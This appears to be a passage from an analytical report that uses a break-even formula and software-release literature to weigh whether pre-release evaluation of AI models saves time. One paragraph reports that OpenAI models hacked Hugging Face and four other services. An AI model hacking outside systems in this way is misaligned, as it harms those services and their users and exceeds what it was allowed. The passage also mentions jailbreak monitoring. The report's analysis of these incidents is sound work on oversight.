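A low *q* for hosted models is plausible because the developer usually decides whether to withdraw them. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for handling incidents with frontier models, warns that developers may set too high a bar for restricting a model, partly because restricting it can harm the company. Customers may not force a withdrawal either. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that buyers usually know little about how much harm an AI system is likely to do, so they can't pay less for a riskier one.

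Regulation can raise *q* by letting a government make the decision, though the chance is hard to estimate in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order against the two models as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. A government can also lengthen *F*, because a developer that has finished its repair may still have to wait for permission to sell the model.

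Developers can shorten *F* by preparing for failures. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports and to start deploying protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Such preparation limits the harm a fault can do, but it also shortens any withdrawal, which weakens the argument that testing before release saves time.

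Running tests alongside other work reduces *e*. The table gives the value that *F* must exceed before evaluation saves time for the hosted model.

| | Evaluation adds 2 weeks | Evaluation adds no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of serious faults force a withdrawal | 54 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Every serious fault forces a withdrawal | 16 weeks | 3 weeks |

In this case, removing the two-week delay lowers the threshold more than making withdrawal certain does. Without the delay, evaluation has to make up only for the repair time.

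A compulsory review before release delays every release by 30 days, but it can reduce *f* as well as *e*. If a two-week evaluation starts when the review does, the developer can complete most of a three-week repair before the review ends, so a fault delays the release by only 5 more days. Evaluation then saves time if *F* is more than about 2.4 weeks, even when only 30% of serious faults force a withdrawal.

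Liability changes the result only if it changes what the developer does, since damages cost money rather than time. A developer that fears a lawsuit may withdraw a faulty model sooner, which raises *q*. It may also spend longer repairing the model before selling it again, which raises *F*. Both changes make evaluation more worthwhile. If the developer keeps selling the model and pays any damages later, none of the six quantities changes.

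### Delays to later models

A withdrawal can also delay the developer's next models, for example by taking engineers away from them. If *G* is the total delay to later models, the condition becomes

*ps*(*q*(*F* + *G*) − *f*) > *e*.

The thresholds in the table now apply to *F* and *G* together. Suppose every serious fault in the hosted model forces a rollback, which still takes a week. Evaluation then saves time if *G* is more than about 15 weeks, as it would be if four later models were each delayed by four weeks.

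The Hugging Face breach gives an idea of how large such delays can be. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also hacked four other services, which the company did not name. The two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training for Astra and the longer hold on its largest training run would add up to 15 weeks only if they affected several models. Both delays followed a failure during testing, not a withdrawal, so they indicate how large *G* could be but not how often a skipped evaluation would cause it.

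Evaluation can delay later models too. In August, early evidence of Astra's hacking ability was one of OpenAI's two reasons for strengthening its safeguards throughout training. If a bad test result delays later models as much as a withdrawal would, counting those delays weakens the case for evaluation, unless every fault would have forced a withdrawal anyway.

Faults that pass to the next model through its training data can delay that model even if nobody withdraws the first one, so this delay is not multiplied by *q*. The delay would have to average about 16 weeks per fault to make evaluation worthwhile for the hosted model.

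### Published models of when to release software

Since about 1980, researchers have studied the related question of when a company should stop testing software and release it. Their models typically add up the costs of testing, late release and bugs that customers find, to find the release date with the lowest total. The models assume that a program has many bugs and that testing finds fewer each day as the number left falls. They therefore calculate how long to test, whereas the break-even formula is for deciding whether to run a particular evaluation at all.

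In an early model by Goel and Okumoto, restated in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), not testing is the better choice when the costs of testing or delay are very high. If fixing faults after release costs far more than the system is worth, the better choice in the model is not to use the system at all, an option the break-even formula leaves out.

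*When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a stopping rule that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988. In its simulated example, finding a bug before release saves a fifth of what a day of testing and delay costs, so the team should keep testing as long as it expects to find more than five bugs a day. The team stops after 82 days, when it has found 989 bugs and an estimated 261 remain.

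The rule assumes that a bug always takes longer to fix after release than before. The equivalent assumption in the break-even formula is that *qF* is greater than *f*, which is false for the hosted model. The 2016 article raises a similar doubt about free software packages that nobody may ever use, and suggests that releasing one could be a good way to find out whether anyone needs it.

Later models allow testing to continue after release. *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age* (Roy and Bagchi, 2004) gives an example in which development ends at time 5. The company pays for each unit of testing time and pays 20 for each bug a customer finds. The cost of a late release rises with the square of the delay.

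| Policy | Best release time | Testing ends | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing stops at release | 23.6 | 23.6 | 6,465 |
| Testing continues after release | 16.7 | 34.7 | 4,573 |
| Testing also starts during development | 15.7 | 33.1 | 4,318 |

Allowing tests after release brings the launch forward and cuts the cost by 29%, but the company tests for longer in total, about 30 time units instead of 19. The first customers also get a worse product, with about 310 bugs remaining at launch by the model's equations, compared with 155 if testing had to finish first. *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* likewise finds that testing after release leads to an earlier release and a lower expected cost for custom-built business software. In that model, the software is also more reliable throughout its life.

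For minor faults, these results support releasing a hosted model early and continuing to test it. They are less useful for serious faults, because Roy and Bagchi assume that all bugs are equally harmful, that the company fixes each one as soon as anyone finds it, and that patches cost almost nothing. But retraining a model takes weeks, and one successful cyberattack could do more harm than thousands of irritating answers.

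*The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) models a program that gains users over time, some of whom report errors. In the model, an error costs the company less if someone finds it while there are still few users. Even so, the company sometimes does better to release later when users report more errors. An update to ChatGPT can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, so OpenAI gets this early period with few users only if it releases the update in stages.

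### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is harm to other people. For every 100 hosted models, evaluation catches 15 serious faults and adds about 240 weeks of delay in total, or 16 weeks per fault. Evaluation is therefore worthwhile for society if an average serious fault does more harm than 16 weeks of the model's availability is worth. The threshold may be higher for the developer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a private developer as counting only part of the harm its release causes. A developer that counted a tenth of the harm would evaluate only if an average serious fault did more harm than about 160 weeks of availability is worth.

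Like time to lasting availability, the formula does not count time on sale before a withdrawal as a benefit. If the 30 days on sale in the two-stage example did count, the test would save 15 days instead of 45.

The formula also leaves out what competitors do. A two-week delay counts the same whether a competitor is about to release a better model or is a year behind. A developer could put a monetary value on each week of delay, but it would have to guess when the competitor will release.

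*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does treat the release date as a strategic choice, though its game has only one AI company. The other players are an attacker, who wants to exploit software flaws, and a defender, who must find them, write patches, test them and wait for users to install them. If both sides get a new model at once, the attacker has the shorter task. Both the defender and the company do better if the defender gets it first, even after counting the company's losses from delaying the public release. The capability estimates come from a panel of language models, so the result is only as reliable as those estimates. A company that releases this way can also run its remaining tests during the defender's head start, which lowers *e* for the public release.

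For open weights, which nobody can withdraw, *q* is zero and *F* has no value, so the formula never favours evaluation. Commey therefore adds a one-time loss for harm that persists after release, and compares four release policies, from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions. Each policy is best for some values of the inputs. The developer then has to estimate how much lasting harm a release could do, which is harder than estimating how many weeks a repair would take.
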